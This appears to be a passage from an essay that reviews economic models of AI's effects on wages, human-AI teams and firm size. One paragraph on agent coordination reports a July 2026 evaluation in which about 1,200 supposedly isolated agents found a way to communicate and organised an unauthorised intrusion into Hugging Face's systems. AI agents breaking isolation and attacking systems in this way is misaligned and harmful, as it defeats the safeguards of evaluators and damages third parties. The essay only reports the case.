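The loss from the last transition is smaller than it seems. The adviser loses a problem that she would certainly have completed, but she spends the time saved on another problem the AI failed to solve, which she has a 70% chance of completing. The net loss is therefore 30% of a solution on average. This holds only if there is a steady supply of other problems, as the model assumes.

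In practice, people and AI probably combine their knowledge some of the time. Suppose they succeed with probability θ. In the example, making the AI better at understanding families raises the wage if θ is below one half and lowers it if θ is above one half. The same improvement to the same AI can therefore help or hurt workers, depending on how well they work with it.

### How well do people and AI combine knowledge?

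Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, offer the closest test. They analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two AI models. They estimated each partner's chance of answering each question correctly alone. On questions that both would probably get wrong, the pairs' accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher than if they had always used the more accurate partner's answer.

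Choosing well between two answers could explain that gain. But the most skilled collaborators also scored 7 points higher than they would have if every question that either partner could answer alone counted as solved. This suggests that they and the AI solved some questions together that neither could solve alone, though the estimate is imprecise (the plausible range is from almost zero to 13.5 points). Skill at working with AI was only moderately related to skill at working alone.

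Being able to converse with the AI seems to matter. When Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to an older experiment, in which people received AI advice and an explanation but could not reply, the pairs did worse than unaided people on every question that the AI got wrong. Their own data are limited to multiple-choice questions and to two models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, which are weak by the standards of late 2026.

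A coding benchmark reported in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) points to more integration. People alone passed 18.9% of its tasks, an AI agent alone passed 0.7%, and the two together passed 31.1%. Choosing the better of their separate answers for each task would give at most 19.6%, even if they never solved the same task. The rest must come from working together or from chance and extra attempts. The benchmark reports only totals, so nobody can check which additional tasks the pairs passed.

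These studies suggest that integration occurs but is far from perfect, and that it varies with the task and the person. This evidence is not enough to tell whether θ is above or below the level at which progress in AI's weak skills starts to lower wages. Ide and Talamàs point out that most studies of human–AI teams do not distinguish between choosing among complete answers and combining partial ones.

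### Should AI stay uneven?

AI developers generally want to remove this unevenness. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has described the goal as consistent intelligence "across the board". The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has argued that AI that resembles people is more likely to replace them, and that developing AI to do what people find hard would do more to expand their opportunities.

In the January 2026 version of the model, either side can be right, depending on the conditions. Without integration, and if people are weak enough in one skill, wages are highest when AI is perfect at everything. People then work with a perfect AI solver, so they succeed at every problem and pay for the AI's time only when they are stuck.

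With full integration, wages are highest when AI is perfect in people's weaker skill and useless in their stronger one, provided people are good enough at the stronger one. If the helping cost is 1/2, a person can then complete the work of two agents and earn almost 2. With an AI that was perfect at everything, she could earn at most 1.

However, this is a weak argument for keeping AI uneven on purpose. An AI that is useless in one skill cannot finish any problem alone, so the owners of compute earn nothing and total output is no higher than wages. In the model, better AI always increases output. As with restrictions on autonomous AI, people might gain more if governments allowed the better AI and taxed part of the income from compute.

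### Why a narrowing gap can mislead

The formula for the adviser's wage shows why human work need not lose value when models improve and the performance gap between a person with AI and AI alone shrinks. This gap is a common measure of what people contribute.

In the model, the gap is the share of all problems solved only with a person's help. The wage is the share of the *AI's failures* solved in this way. The two are linked by

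gap = wage × (1 − F(a)).

The adviser's wage can rise even as the gap between the team's success rate and the AI's narrows, because better AI fails less often and she can support more agents. In the example without integration, this happens when the AI gets better at understanding families. AI alone goes from solving 40% of problems to 50%, and the team from 70% to 78%, so the gap narrows from 30 points to 28. The adviser now supports two agents instead of 1.67, so her wage rises from 0.50 to 0.56. If AI could solve 90% of problems and she could solve eight of every ten failures, the gap would be only 8 points, but she would support ten agents and earn 0.80.

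*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) shows how striking the gap can be. Merali gave professional tasks to over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, and randomly assigned each participant to work without AI or with one of 13 AI models. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the participant's pay. The graders also assessed what the models produced alone on the tasks that needed only analysis and writing.

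On these tasks, people averaged a grade of 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it. Models working alone scored about half a point higher for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best scored above 6. Yet people with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used. People improved the weakest models' work by up to a point and made the strongest models' work worse by as much as 1.7 points.

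The flat line is based on 167 graded tasks, too few to rule out a rise of about a quarter of a point for each tenfold increase in computing power. Even that rise would be only half as steep as the one for AI alone, which is based on 109 responses from 11 models.

Merali concludes that users cap what the best AI models can achieve. This may be true of people who work on every task with a chatbot, but it does not measure the value of human work in the economic model, where a person sees only the problems that the AI could not solve. She cannot spoil the AI's successes, so the gap cannot be negative. Merali's participants handled every task, including those that the AI would have done well alone. To estimate the wage in the economic model, researchers would have to give people only the AI's failures and record how many they solved and how long they took. The experiment therefore does not show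 whether human work is losing value.

Grades also don't measure how long tasks take. Merali finds that tasks took 8% less time for each year of progress in AI models. But this estimate counts people without AI as users of a model from November 2022, so part of the trend comes from having any AI. Among people with AI, those with larger models were only slightly faster, and the difference could be due to chance.

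### When people make AI's work worse

Other studies have found results like Merali's. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to combine the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In six medical settings covered by *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone.

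One explanation is that people misjudge how much an AI's opinion adds to their own. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that a more capable AI can make a human-AI team less accurate, depending on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's and how the person combines the two. For instance, if both relied on the same X-ray, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

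Dividing the work may avoid some of this damage. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies differed in other ways too. Work is divided in a similar way in the Turing Valley model, but there everyone can tell when the AI has failed. In practice, a tax return or consulting report may look finished and still be wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) is mainly about how an AI that is very good on average can be hard to use productively if people cannot tell where it is reliable. They then have to check its successes as well as its failures, which uses up the time that screening was supposed to save.

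*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, where AI handled some chats first. When a question exceeded the AI's abilities, a human agent could take over without any measurable loss of quality, though the chat took longer. Tuck School of Business's summary, *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, adds that chats reserved for people became slightly faster and earned better ratings. This is what one would expect if AI freed human time for other problems.

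The arrangement worked much worse when the system handed a chat to a human agent because the customer had become frustrated or sceptical. Ratings fell by 0.93 points, and the share of customers who had to try again rose by 6 percentage points. When human agents chose to step in themselves, ratings fell by only 0.52 points and fewer customers had to try again. In the model, a failed attempt by AI takes up the person's time but leaves the problem unchanged. At Alibaba, a failed attempt could also frustrate the customer, which makes the human agent less likely to succeed and makes it less useful to have AI go first.

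## Do firms become larger, smaller or flatter?

One person can supervise many AI agents only if they rarely fail or need help. AI's abilities therefore affect the size and shape of firms as well as people's jobs.

In Ide and Talamàs's knowledge hierarchy, basic AI makes firms smaller, less productive and less decentralised, and advanced AI does the reverse. In their 2024 draft, they measure a firm's size by its output and its productivity by output per worker, human or AI. They treat a wide span of control as a sign of decentralisation because it means workers solve most problems themselves. The table applies these measures to the worked example, with 100 million people, and counts only firms that have both a solver and workers.

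| | Before AI | AI at 0.425 | AI at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 23.6 million | 46.7 million | 29.3 million |
| Lowest productivity | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Widest span of control | 8.5 | 3.5 | 13.3 |
| Output of the smallest firm | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Output of the largest firm | 8.5 | 3.5 | 13.3 |
| Average output | 2.9 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Average number of people | 4.2 | 1.9 | 3.4 |

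The largest firms employ the most knowledgeable workers. Basic AI turns these workers into solvers, so those firms disappear. Many of the new firms have a former worker as their solver, so they solve a smaller share of problems than any firm did before. Total output still rises, partly because there are about twice as many teams. Advanced AI instead turns the weakest solvers into workers, so their firms disappear. The best solvers get agents that seldom need help.

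Measured by number of employees, the average firm becomes smaller in both cases, even though advanced AI raises its output by more than half. Ide and Talamàs describe the largest firms under advanced AI as having "scale but no mass": each consists of one person who supervises about 13 agents and produces 13.3 units with them. Before AI, the largest firms needed nine or ten people to produce 8.5 units.

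This model cannot show whether firms lose layers of management, because it allows only two. It also treats each solver and her team as a separate firm, so a bigger economy has more firms rather than bigger ones. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) presents a related model in which firms choose how much their workers know. In that model, the span of control first narrows and then widens as AI takes over more of the workers' tasks. Under some conditions, the hierarchy collapses into a single layer of workers who can solve every problem.

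### What limits the size of a firm?

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), all researchers at Google DeepMind, ask why one firm does not employ everyone and whether AI could change that. Their model distinguishes two abilities of people and AI agents. Competence is skill at the work itself, such as coding or writing. Coordination is the ability to work well with others, including communicating clearly and pursuing the same goals.

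Competence raises output by the same proportion in a firm of any size, while coordination determines how output changes as the firm grows. In the paper's main example,

output per member = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1).

Here L is the firm's competence, m is its number of members (people and agents), and c is their average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. The last term combines the gain from having more colleagues' work to build on with the loss from splitting attention among those colleagues. The loss is greater when c is below 1.

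As the firm grows, the middle term rises at a proportional rate of 1.75/(1 + m)², and the last term falls at a rate of (1 − c)/(1 + m). Output per member peaks where the two rates are equal, which gives the best size:

m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1.

The best size is 6 members when c is 0.75, about 57 when it is 0.97, and 174 when it is 0.99. The closer c is to 1, the more a small improvement in coordination raises the best size. Competence does not appear in the formula, so more competent members make a firm more productive without changing its best size.

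In a firm of people and AI agents, growth can lead to further growth. Suppose half the members are people with a coordination of 0.75 and half are agents with 0.85. The average is 0.80 and the best size is about 8 members. If the agents improve to 0.95, the best size rises to about 11. Larger firms benefit more from good coordination, so the firm also has a reason to replace people with agents. If agents then make up 80% of its members, the average reaches 0.91 and the best size is 18. When people coordinate better than AI, replacing them with agents lowers the average and slows the firm's growth.

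### Six coders, six writers and two coordinators

Imas and colleagues invent an economy of fourteen people to show what teams can do. Six coders have a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and six writers have the reverse. All twelve specialists score 0.75 on coordination. The two coordinators have a skill of only 1 in each task but score 0.97 on coordination.

A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills:

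L = 2/(1/coding + 1/writing).

This kind of average is low when either skill is weak. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8 and a coordinator alone has 1. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5.

Six coders produce 3.6 units each if they work alone and 5.0 each if they form a firm. A firm of three coders and three writers produces 13.8 units per person. Two such firms produce 165 units in total, slightly more than the 159 that the same twelve specialists produce as one firm.

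Adding a coordinator to a team of six lowers its competence from 5 to 4.4, but raises its average coordination enough to increase total output from 83 to 91. If each unit of output sells for 0.30 times the cost of running one AI agent, a specialist earns 4.15 times that cost and a coordinator 2.41 times. A coordinator working alone would earn only 0.70 times that cost, less than anyone else, so a test of individual ability would badly underestimate her value.

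For the same reason, a firm of AI agents can produce less per member than a team of people, even if each agent is better than the average person. Suppose an AI agent has a skill of 4 in both tasks and a coordination of 0.75. Its competence is more than twice that of any person in the example working alone. But copies of the agent all have the same strengths, so a firm of six copies still has a competence of 4. It produces 11.0 units per copy, 20% less than the balanced human team produces per person. Imas and colleagues call the advantage that people get from combining different skills "mosaic intelligence".

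This advantage would shrink if firms could combine different AI models, such as one good at coding and another good at writing. Imas and colleagues, like Ide and Talamàs, assume a single kind of AI.

### When coordination passes 1

Human firms stop benefiting from growth because people have limited attention, lose information when they hand work over, and have different interests. Copies of an AI model may avoid some of these problems because they can pass on everything they have worked out and share one objective.

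If c is above 1, output per agent keeps rising as the firm grows, so no size is too large. Doubling an already large firm raises output per agent by about 3.5% when c is 1.05 and by 52% when c is 1.6. One firm can therefore always produce more cheaply than two firms half its size. Imas and colleagues prove that, in a large enough market, almost all production ends up in firms about as big as the whole market. When c is below 1, each firm's share of the market shrinks towards zero as the market grows.

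Human firms can survive in small markets because an AI firm doesn't have enough room to grow there. The giant firm may not keep growing, because as coordination improves further, fewer agents can produce everything buyers want. The number of agents then falls even as output rises. Imas and colleagues also name practical obstacles to such a giant, including regulation, limited computing capacity and competition between AI providers.

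The next table shows what happens to the fourteen people in four cases. "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) has the same competence and coordination as the average of the fourteen. "Supercompetent" AI is better than everyone at both tasks, "supercooperative" AI has coordination above 1, and superintelligence has both advantages. The people can work in a very large market or in a niche market where buyers want at most 200 units. Anyone who stays out of these firms gets 0.25.

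| | No AI | Minimal AGI | Supercompetent AI | Supercooperative AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's skill in each task | | 1.69 | 12 | 1.69 | 12 |
| AI's coordination | | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| Best size of an all-AI firm | | 7 | 7 | no limit | no limit |
| Specialist's wage | 4.15 | 2.90 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Coordinator's wage | 2.41 | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Specialists employed | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
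| Coordinators employed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.97 | 0 |

(The model allows fractions of a firm, which is why one column has 0.97 coordinators.)

Minimal AGI lowers wages without putting anyone out of work. Firms can run as many agents as they like, so they expand until the price of output falls from 0.30 to 0.20, the cost of producing it with AI. People's wages fall with the price.

Supercompetent AI lowers the price to about 0.03 and reverses the ranking of wages, so that coordinators earn more than specialists. The most that a firm of seven agents would pay for a coordinator is

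1/12 + (0.97 − 0.78) × ln(8) ≈ 0.48.

The first term is her skill at the tasks relative to an agent's. The second is the value of her better coordination, which increases with firm size. Specialists don't have this advantage over the agents and work in the niche market instead.

Supercooperative AI removes the coordinators' advantage, but the specialists keep their jobs even when AI is better at everything. In the superintelligence case, two human firms of six make 165 of the 187 units sold in the niche market because the AI firm cannot grow large enough there to undercut them. However, the AI in this case has only just passed the threshold, and the specialists' wage of 0.27 is barely above the 0.25 they could get elsewhere. Imas and colleagues do not examine how employment would change if superintelligence improved further.

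The fall in wages looks smaller when measured in goods. A specialist's wage buys about 14 units of the niche market's product in all four cases, compared with 13.8 at the price before AI. Relative to the cost of compute, her pay falls by about 30% with minimal AGI and by at least 90% in the other three cases, because the product becomes cheaper. Whether she is worse off depends on how much of her income she spends on things that AI does not make cheaper, such as land, and the model does not include these.

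### How close is AI to the threshold?

Imas and colleagues conclude that current AI is well below that level. In the early experiments they cite, doubling the number of agents in a team raised its output by 40% to 60%. Output grew in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, and this power corresponds to c in a large firm. The estimates do not count the value of finishing sooner, which is often the reason for using many agents.

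A case from July 2026 suggests that a single number for coordination may be too simple. During a cybersecurity evaluation, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. They then organised an unauthorised intrusion by 700 agents into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure of coordination because the agents did not do their assigned work, but it also shows that hundreds of agents can act together. An employer needs agents that communicate well and pursue the firm's goals, and better communication does not guarantee that they will pursue those goals.

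AI agents also seem to need hierarchies. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training AI organisations in which a chief executive agent hires other agents. Early in training, every specialist typically reported directly to the chief executive. Later, the chief executive hired lead agents, such as a lead developer that built the first version of a game for others to extend.

A hierarchy reduces communication. If 100 agents all deal with one another, each has 99 contacts. If each agent except the top one reports to a single superior, the average is about two. The experiment suggests that agents face some of the same limits as people, but also shows that training can teach them to organise around those limits.

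### Gradual and sudden job losses

Steady progress in AI can reduce employment slowly or all at once, depending on whether people and AI work in the same firms. To compare the two cases, Imas and colleagues raise the income people can get outside these firms from 0.25 to 1, which equals the cost of an AI agent.

In one case, a firm serving the niche market employs specialists alongside agents. AI's coordination stays at 0.96, while its skill in each task rises from 3 to 3.4. The firm employs 4.6 specialists at the start, 2.4 when AI's skill reaches 3.15, and none from about 3.3. The number falls gradually because the remaining specialists still add something that the agents lack.

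In the other case, AI's skill in each task stays at 4 while its coordination rises from 0.80. All twelve specialists have jobs until coordination reaches 0.852. By then they work in all-human firms, which compete with all-AI firms on cost. At 0.852 the two kinds of firm are equally cheap, and any further improvement in AI puts all twelve out of work.

This sudden loss happens well before AI's coordination reaches 1, so it does not require firms of unlimited size. Wages fall from 1.14 to 1 on the way to the threshold, which gives some warning, but employment stays stable until the loss. If people and AI mostly work in separate firms, stable employment is therefore weak evidence that the human jobs are safe.

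### When reorganisation reverses a change in wages

Imas and colleagues divide AI's effect on a person's wage into two parts. The technology effect is how her wage would change if her firm kept the same size and staff. The reorganisation effect comes from changes in the firm's size, its share of agents and its mix of human skills.

The reorganisation effect can outweigh the technology effect. The firm of seven supercompetent agents would pay up to 1.58 to hire someone with the coordinators' task skills but a coordination of 1.5. If AI's coordination improved from 0.78 to 0.90 and the firm still had seven agents, it would pay her at most 1.30, because her coordination would be less useful. But the best size for the firm would now be between 16 and 17 agents, and good coordination is worth more in a larger firm, so it would pay her up to 1.80. The technology effect is −0.28 and the reorganisation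 effect is +0.50.

Imas and colleagues find the same pattern in a computed example with two types of people. As AI improves, the coordinator's wage first rises and then falls. If firms did not reorganise, it would fall from the start. The coordinator in their example also has a coordination of 1.5, which is hard to reconcile with their argument that human organisations cannot benefit from growth without limit. For someone with a coordination of 0.97, the same improvement in AI would cut the most the firm would pay them from 0.48 to 0.28. So the reversal is possible in the model, but these examples do not show that it is likely.

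Reorganisation can also lower pay by closing firms. A few small human firms can keep wages up if they compete for the same workers as other employers. When they close, wages can fall by more than you would expect from their share of output.

### How many people can a manager supervise?

Imas and colleagues assume that AI firms can operate without any people. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) assumes instead that some decisions always require a person. In a newsroom, for example, AI can draft routine reports, but an editor still has to decide whether to publish a contested story.

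Each subordinate in this model takes up a share t of a manager's time:

t = f + (t₀ − f)/(1 + K).

Here t₀ is the share before AI, K is the amount of AI that helps with coordination, and f is the part that AI cannot reduce. The manager's span of control is 1/t. As K grows, t falls towards f, so the span can never exceed 1/f.

Farach, who works at Microsoft, uses t₀ = 0.3 as an illustration, which gives an initial span of 3.3 people per manager. If f is 0.06, the span can rise to at most 16.7. In the long run, a firm with 1,000 workers would then need about 64 managers in three layers, down from about 430 in six. If f were zero, the span would grow without limit and the need for managers would shrink towards zero.

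AI may also change pay differences between managers. If AI helps the most skilled managers first, their teams and pay grow first, and inequality rises. When f is the same for everyone, the other managers eventually catch up and the inequality disappears. When f varies, lasting differences in pay depend on who can make the remaining decisions fastest. These results assume a fixed group of managers and a fixed rule for dividing output between managers and their teams.

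Nobody has measured f. The limit also requires the remaining decisions to take more time as the team grows. A manager who spends one day a week on project-wide decisions, whatever the project's size, has less time for her team, but AI can still widen her span without limit. Firms may also find ways to avoid difficult decisions. When it is cheap to have agents try several alternatives and compare the results, a manager need not choose between them in advance.

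### Will firm sizes split?

AI can also make it easier for firms to work with one another. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms do work themselves when doing so costs less than finding, negotiating with and checking outside suppliers. If AI makes it cheaper to use suppliers, firms have less reason to do the work themselves.

*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) predicts that activity will move from large integrated firms to tiny specialists, coordinated by companies that do little else. Linking 100 suppliers' systems directly to one another means maintaining up to 4,950 connections, whereas a common technical standard reduces this to 100, one per supplier. The paper also argues that specialists can spread the cost of keeping their knowledge up to date over many clients, which matters most in fields that change quickly.

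The prediction holds only if customers can change their main computer systems cheaply, suppliers can agree on standards, and checking the result doesn't become too expensive as more suppliers contribute to a task. The savings disappear if every new combination of suppliers needs its own tests.

Even where small specialists flourish, the companies that provide AI models, cloud computing or marketplaces may become very large. There could then be many tiny firms and a few giants, with less in between. Klein and Wieczorek have a commercial interest in this prediction because they founded a company that builds software for this kind of arrangement. However, they propose testing it by checking whether the cost of adding a supplier stays roughly constant as the network grows.

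### Which level of a hierarchy goes first?

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) compares the cost of a person and an AI agent at each level of a firm, including the risk of mistakes, legal problems and damage to the firm's reputation. A firm gives a task to AI when the agent's total cost is lower, so a small change in costs can move a whole task from people to AI.

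The common suggestion that AI will replace middle managers first holds in this model only if the savings from replacing people and the feasibility of doing so change with rank so that they cross only once. This could happen if senior people cost more but are harder to replace. Middle managers might then be expensive enough to be worth replacing, while AI could still do their work. With other patterns, the top or bottom level could be the most exposed.

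To predict flatter firms, the model must also assume that, once AI is available, removing a layer does not raise costs in any hierarchy deeper than the one the firm would choose without AI. This comes close to assuming the conclusion. The model is more useful for showing what a flatter firm requires of its remaining managers. If 1,000 workers have three levels of managers above them and each manager supervises 10 people, removing one level means the remaining managers must supervise about 32 people each on average.

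### Why the models disagree

Better AI skills widen spans of control in Ide and Talamàs's model but leave the best size of a firm unchanged in Imas and colleagues' model. Ide and Talamàs model the firm as a knowledge hierarchy, where workers take up a solver's time only when they are stuck, so an agent that solves more problems also needs less coordination. Imas and colleagues treat solving problems and working with little coordination as separate abilities, because even brilliant agents can duplicate one another's work. Firms could find out which model is closer to the truth by recording how much time managers spend on problems that agents could not solve, and how much they spend making the agents' work fit together.

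The models also treat compute differently. In Ide and Talamàs's model, the amount of compute is fixed and output always sells at the same price, so total wages rise when autonomous AI arrives. In Imas and colleagues' model, firms can run any number of agents at a constant cost per agent. Output becomes cheaper as AI improves, and wages fall relative to the cost of running an agent, even when workers can still buy the same amount of output.

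If agents have a coordination of 1.05, a firm made up only of agents has no limit on its best size. But suppose Farach is right that some decisions need a person, and a firm must employ one person with a coordination of 0.75 for every four agents. The firm's average coordination is then 0.99, and its best size is 174 members. A fairly small human role could therefore stop firms from growing without limit, provided that it grows in step with the number of agents.

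Klein and Wieczorek expect smaller firms mainly because they assume that AI reduces the cost of working across firms' boundaries more than the cost of coordinating inside them. They acknowledge that cheaper internal coordination, on its own, would favour larger firms. Both costs could fall, and by different amounts in different industries.

Banerjee and colleagues reach more definite conclusions about who loses a job because they take the cost of employing people as given. In general equilibrium, where wages can adjust, people whom AI could replace may take other roles or lower pay, as the weakest solvers do when advanced AI is introduced into a knowledge hierarchy. Comparing costs within one firm can show which jobs are at risk, but not what happens to the people who hold them.

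All these results are scenarios, not forecasts, because the values of c, f and the costs of checking were chosen to illustrate how the models work, not estimated from real firms. To make the scenarios easier to test, Imas and colleagues recommend measuring how output changes with the number of identical AI agents when each has the same amount of compute. They also want data on firms to include the compute that runs agents as well as the number of employees, since a firm with five people and a thousand agents would otherwise look like a small business.

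## What happens to labour income if computing power outgrows the work available?

In Ide and Talamàs's main model, there is always more work than AI agents can do, so everyone has a job, and total wages rise. In an extension to their 2024 draft, they let computing power outgrow the available work.

### More agents than problems to solve

The extension fixes the number of production opportunities, meaning pieces of work that somebody will pay for, such as a contract that needs drafting. Before AI, there are more opportunities than people can take on, so they cost nothing. Once there is more compute than work, some compute sits idle and its price falls to zero. Firms then compete for opportunities, and the price of each one rises to z_AI, the average output an AI agent can produce from it using free compute.

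Suppose again that AI can solve 42.5% of problems. A firm that gave an opportunity to someone who can solve 30% would lose money even if she worked for free. Free advice from an AI would raise her success rate to 42.5%, but an agent can do equally well without her. Everyone who knows less than the AI is therefore unemployed. Everyone who knows more supervises agents and earns

w(z) = n(z_AI) × (z − z_AI).

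Someone with knowledge 0.5 earns 0.26, down from 0.623 before AI. She would earn even less working alone, because she would have to pay 0.425 for an opportunity that yields 0.5. The best solver still earns 2.

If knowledge is spread evenly, total wages are (1 − z_AI)/(2h), or 1 − z_AI when the helping cost h is 1/2. The table shows income per head of the population, and the rows where compute exceeds the available work are based on two opportunities per person.

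| | Before AI | AI at 0.425 | AI at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wages if work exceeds compute | 0.692 | 0.760 | 0.713 |
| Total wages if compute exceeds work | | 0.575 | 0.150 |
| Share of people without work | 0% | 42.5% | 85% |
| Share of people who earn more than before AI | | 37% | 5% |
| Income from owning opportunities | 0 | 0.850 | 1.700 |

Total wages fall only if the AI can solve more than about 31% of problems. An AI that can solve 25% would put a quarter of people out of work, but total wages would still reach 0.75 because free agents would greatly raise the solvers' pay.

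The formula also holds only if there are at least 1/h opportunities per person, which is two in the example, but the draft requires only more than one. With fewer than two, there would not be enough work for everyone who knows more than the AI, and total wages would be lower still.

The fall in wages could come with little warning. In the main model, if there are ten opportunities per person, wages stay the same until there is enough compute for about nine agents per person. By ten agents per person, everyone who knows less than the AI earns nothing.

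In practice, compute would not stay free, for the same reason that advice would not. If running an agent cost 0.05, owners would add compute only until the price of compute fell to 0.05. People would then still have jobs but earn very little. Someone who knew as much as the AI would earn 0.05, and someone who knew nothing would earn 0.025.

The result also depends on the extension's assumption that the number of opportunities is fixed. Ide and Talamàs point out that when compute is free and opportunities are valuable, people have a reason to use labour and compute to create more opportunities, for instance by finding new customers.

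### AI that can solve everything

Ide and Talamàs assume that AI always fails at some problems, because the equilibrium jumps once AI can solve them all. If AI can solve 99.9% of problems, the best human solver can support 2,000 agents and still earns 2, but if it can solve every problem, there are none left for her to solve.

Suppose there is still more work than compute. An agent costs 1, which is what it produces alone, and every person becomes a worker with an AI solver. She completes every problem and pays for the AI's time when she is stuck, so her wage is

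w(z) = 1 − h(1 − z).

In the example, wages range from 0.50 to 1 and average 0.75 per person, which is more than before AI. But roughly the most knowledgeable fifth of people earn less, and the best solver's pay falls from 1.578 to 1. Even with a perfect AI, people still have paid work as long as there is too little compute to do everything. If compute exceeds the work available, every wage is zero and the owners of opportunities receive all income.

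### AI as a huge increase in labour

Aggregate models describe the economy by its total labour, capital and other resources, without representing individual workers, solvers or firms. Barnett's (2025) essay for the research group Epoch AI, *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses one to study AI that can replace people in all work, including physical work. Deploying such AI is like adding an enormous number of workers.

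In the textbook economy used earlier for immigration, Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7, wages halve if agents multiply the workforce by ten while capital stays fixed, and fall by 75% if they multiply it by a hundred. This is the short-run effect of immigration on a much larger scale. Barnett thinks capital could lag behind because the world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be an enormous task.

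AI could also help to build railways and factories, and if capital grew as fast as labour, wages would recover. Barnett's longer-run argument therefore rests on resources that investment cannot increase, such as land. Suppose land receives 5% of income:

Y = A × L^0.65 × K^0.30 × W^0.05,

where W is the amount of land. Multiplying both labour and capital by ten now lowers wages by 11%, and it takes a millionfold increase to halve them. A 12% improvement in technology, A, is enough to offset each tenfold increase. Land is a weak drag in this example, though it would be a stronger one if its share of income rose as it became scarcer.

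Wages then fall in the long run only if technology stops improving. Barnett argues that it must stop eventually, because productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That is a good reason to think growth will end at some point, but it is little guide to the next hundred years. Barnett's personal guess, which is not a result of the model, is that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

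When wages fell below subsistence in the past, people starved, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. If AI can replace people, this scarcity no longer puts a floor under wages, which can fall to the cost of running an agent. Barnett also answers the common objection that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. That advantage means they can gain from trading with AI, but it doesn't guarantee that the work will pay enough to live on.

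### What if capital keeps up?

Other economists are more optimistic. Caselli and Manning (2019) argue in *Robot arithmetic* that new technology is unlikely to lower everyone's wages. They also find that it raises the average wage if investment goods, such as machines, become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they appear to have done in the data.

*Robot Arithmetic*, a 2017 discussion paper by Caselli and Manning, contains a simple version of the argument. Suppose an economy produces 100 and has capital worth 300, which must earn 10% a year to cover interest and wear. Capital receives 30 and workers receive 70. A new technology then raises output from the same inputs to 110. If investors still require 10%, capital still receives 30, and workers receive 80. Investors may add capital until the last unit produces just enough to cover its 10%, but this does not reduce workers' pay.

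The argument assumes that the required return stays constant. If it rose to 14%, capital would receive 42 and workers only 68. Caselli and Manning see no clear reason why technology would raise the required return in the long run. Wages could also fall if firms could raise prices further above costs, or if production depended on another scarce resource, such as a rare mineral.

Caselli and Manning acknowledge that the argument does not cover robots identical to people. With such robots, labour would no longer limit production, and in Caselli and Manning's long-run comparison wages and the prices of all goods would fall to zero. The argument is therefore a good reply to the fear that better machines must hurt the average worker, but not to Barnett, who assumes that AI can replace people completely.

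### Wages tied to the cost of compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) makes the same assumption as Barnett but reaches a more hopeful conclusion about wages. Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that AI can do all work if it has enough compute, and that compute keeps growing. Under these assumptions, wages settle at or below the value of the compute needed to replace people.

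For example, if replacing a worker takes 10 units of compute and each unit could add 2 units of output elsewhere, employing her frees enough compute to produce 20 units of output. Firms will not pay her more than that, and competition stops them from paying less if AI does the same work alongside her. If AI then needs half as much compute for every kind of work, replacing her takes 5 units, but each could add 4 units of output elsewhere, so she still earns 20. Her wage falls if AI improves mainly at her own job.

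Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy cannot keep growing, from supplementary work. Energy production might be bottleneck work, for example, and live entertainment supplementary. AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work entirely to people. Wages for that work do not rise indefinitely, because firms would automate it if it became too expensive.

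Wages level off while output keeps growing with compute, so labour's share of income falls. If all human work is worth 100 units of compute and the economy has another 100 units, labour receives at most half of all income. If the economy has another 9,900 units instead, labour receives at most 1%.

Even so, total wages never fall below their level before AI. Restrepo argues that a group of people could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If their combined wages in the AI economy were lower than that, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible in an efficient economy.

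This argument fails if people need anything else that is scarce. In Ide and Talamàs's extension, people who set up such a zone would have to pay for production opportunities that used to be free. Restrepo acknowledges this problem for land, but shows that the combined income from wages and other scarce resources would still rise. The extension is consistent with this result. With AI at 0.425, wages and income from opportunities total 1.425 per person, compared with 0.692 before AI.

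This outcome may arrive gradually or suddenly. If compute is scarce, firms automate work gradually as more compute becomes available. If compute is plentiful and AI lacks only the ability to do some task, then once AI learns that task, wages drop suddenly for people who have no other task to move to.

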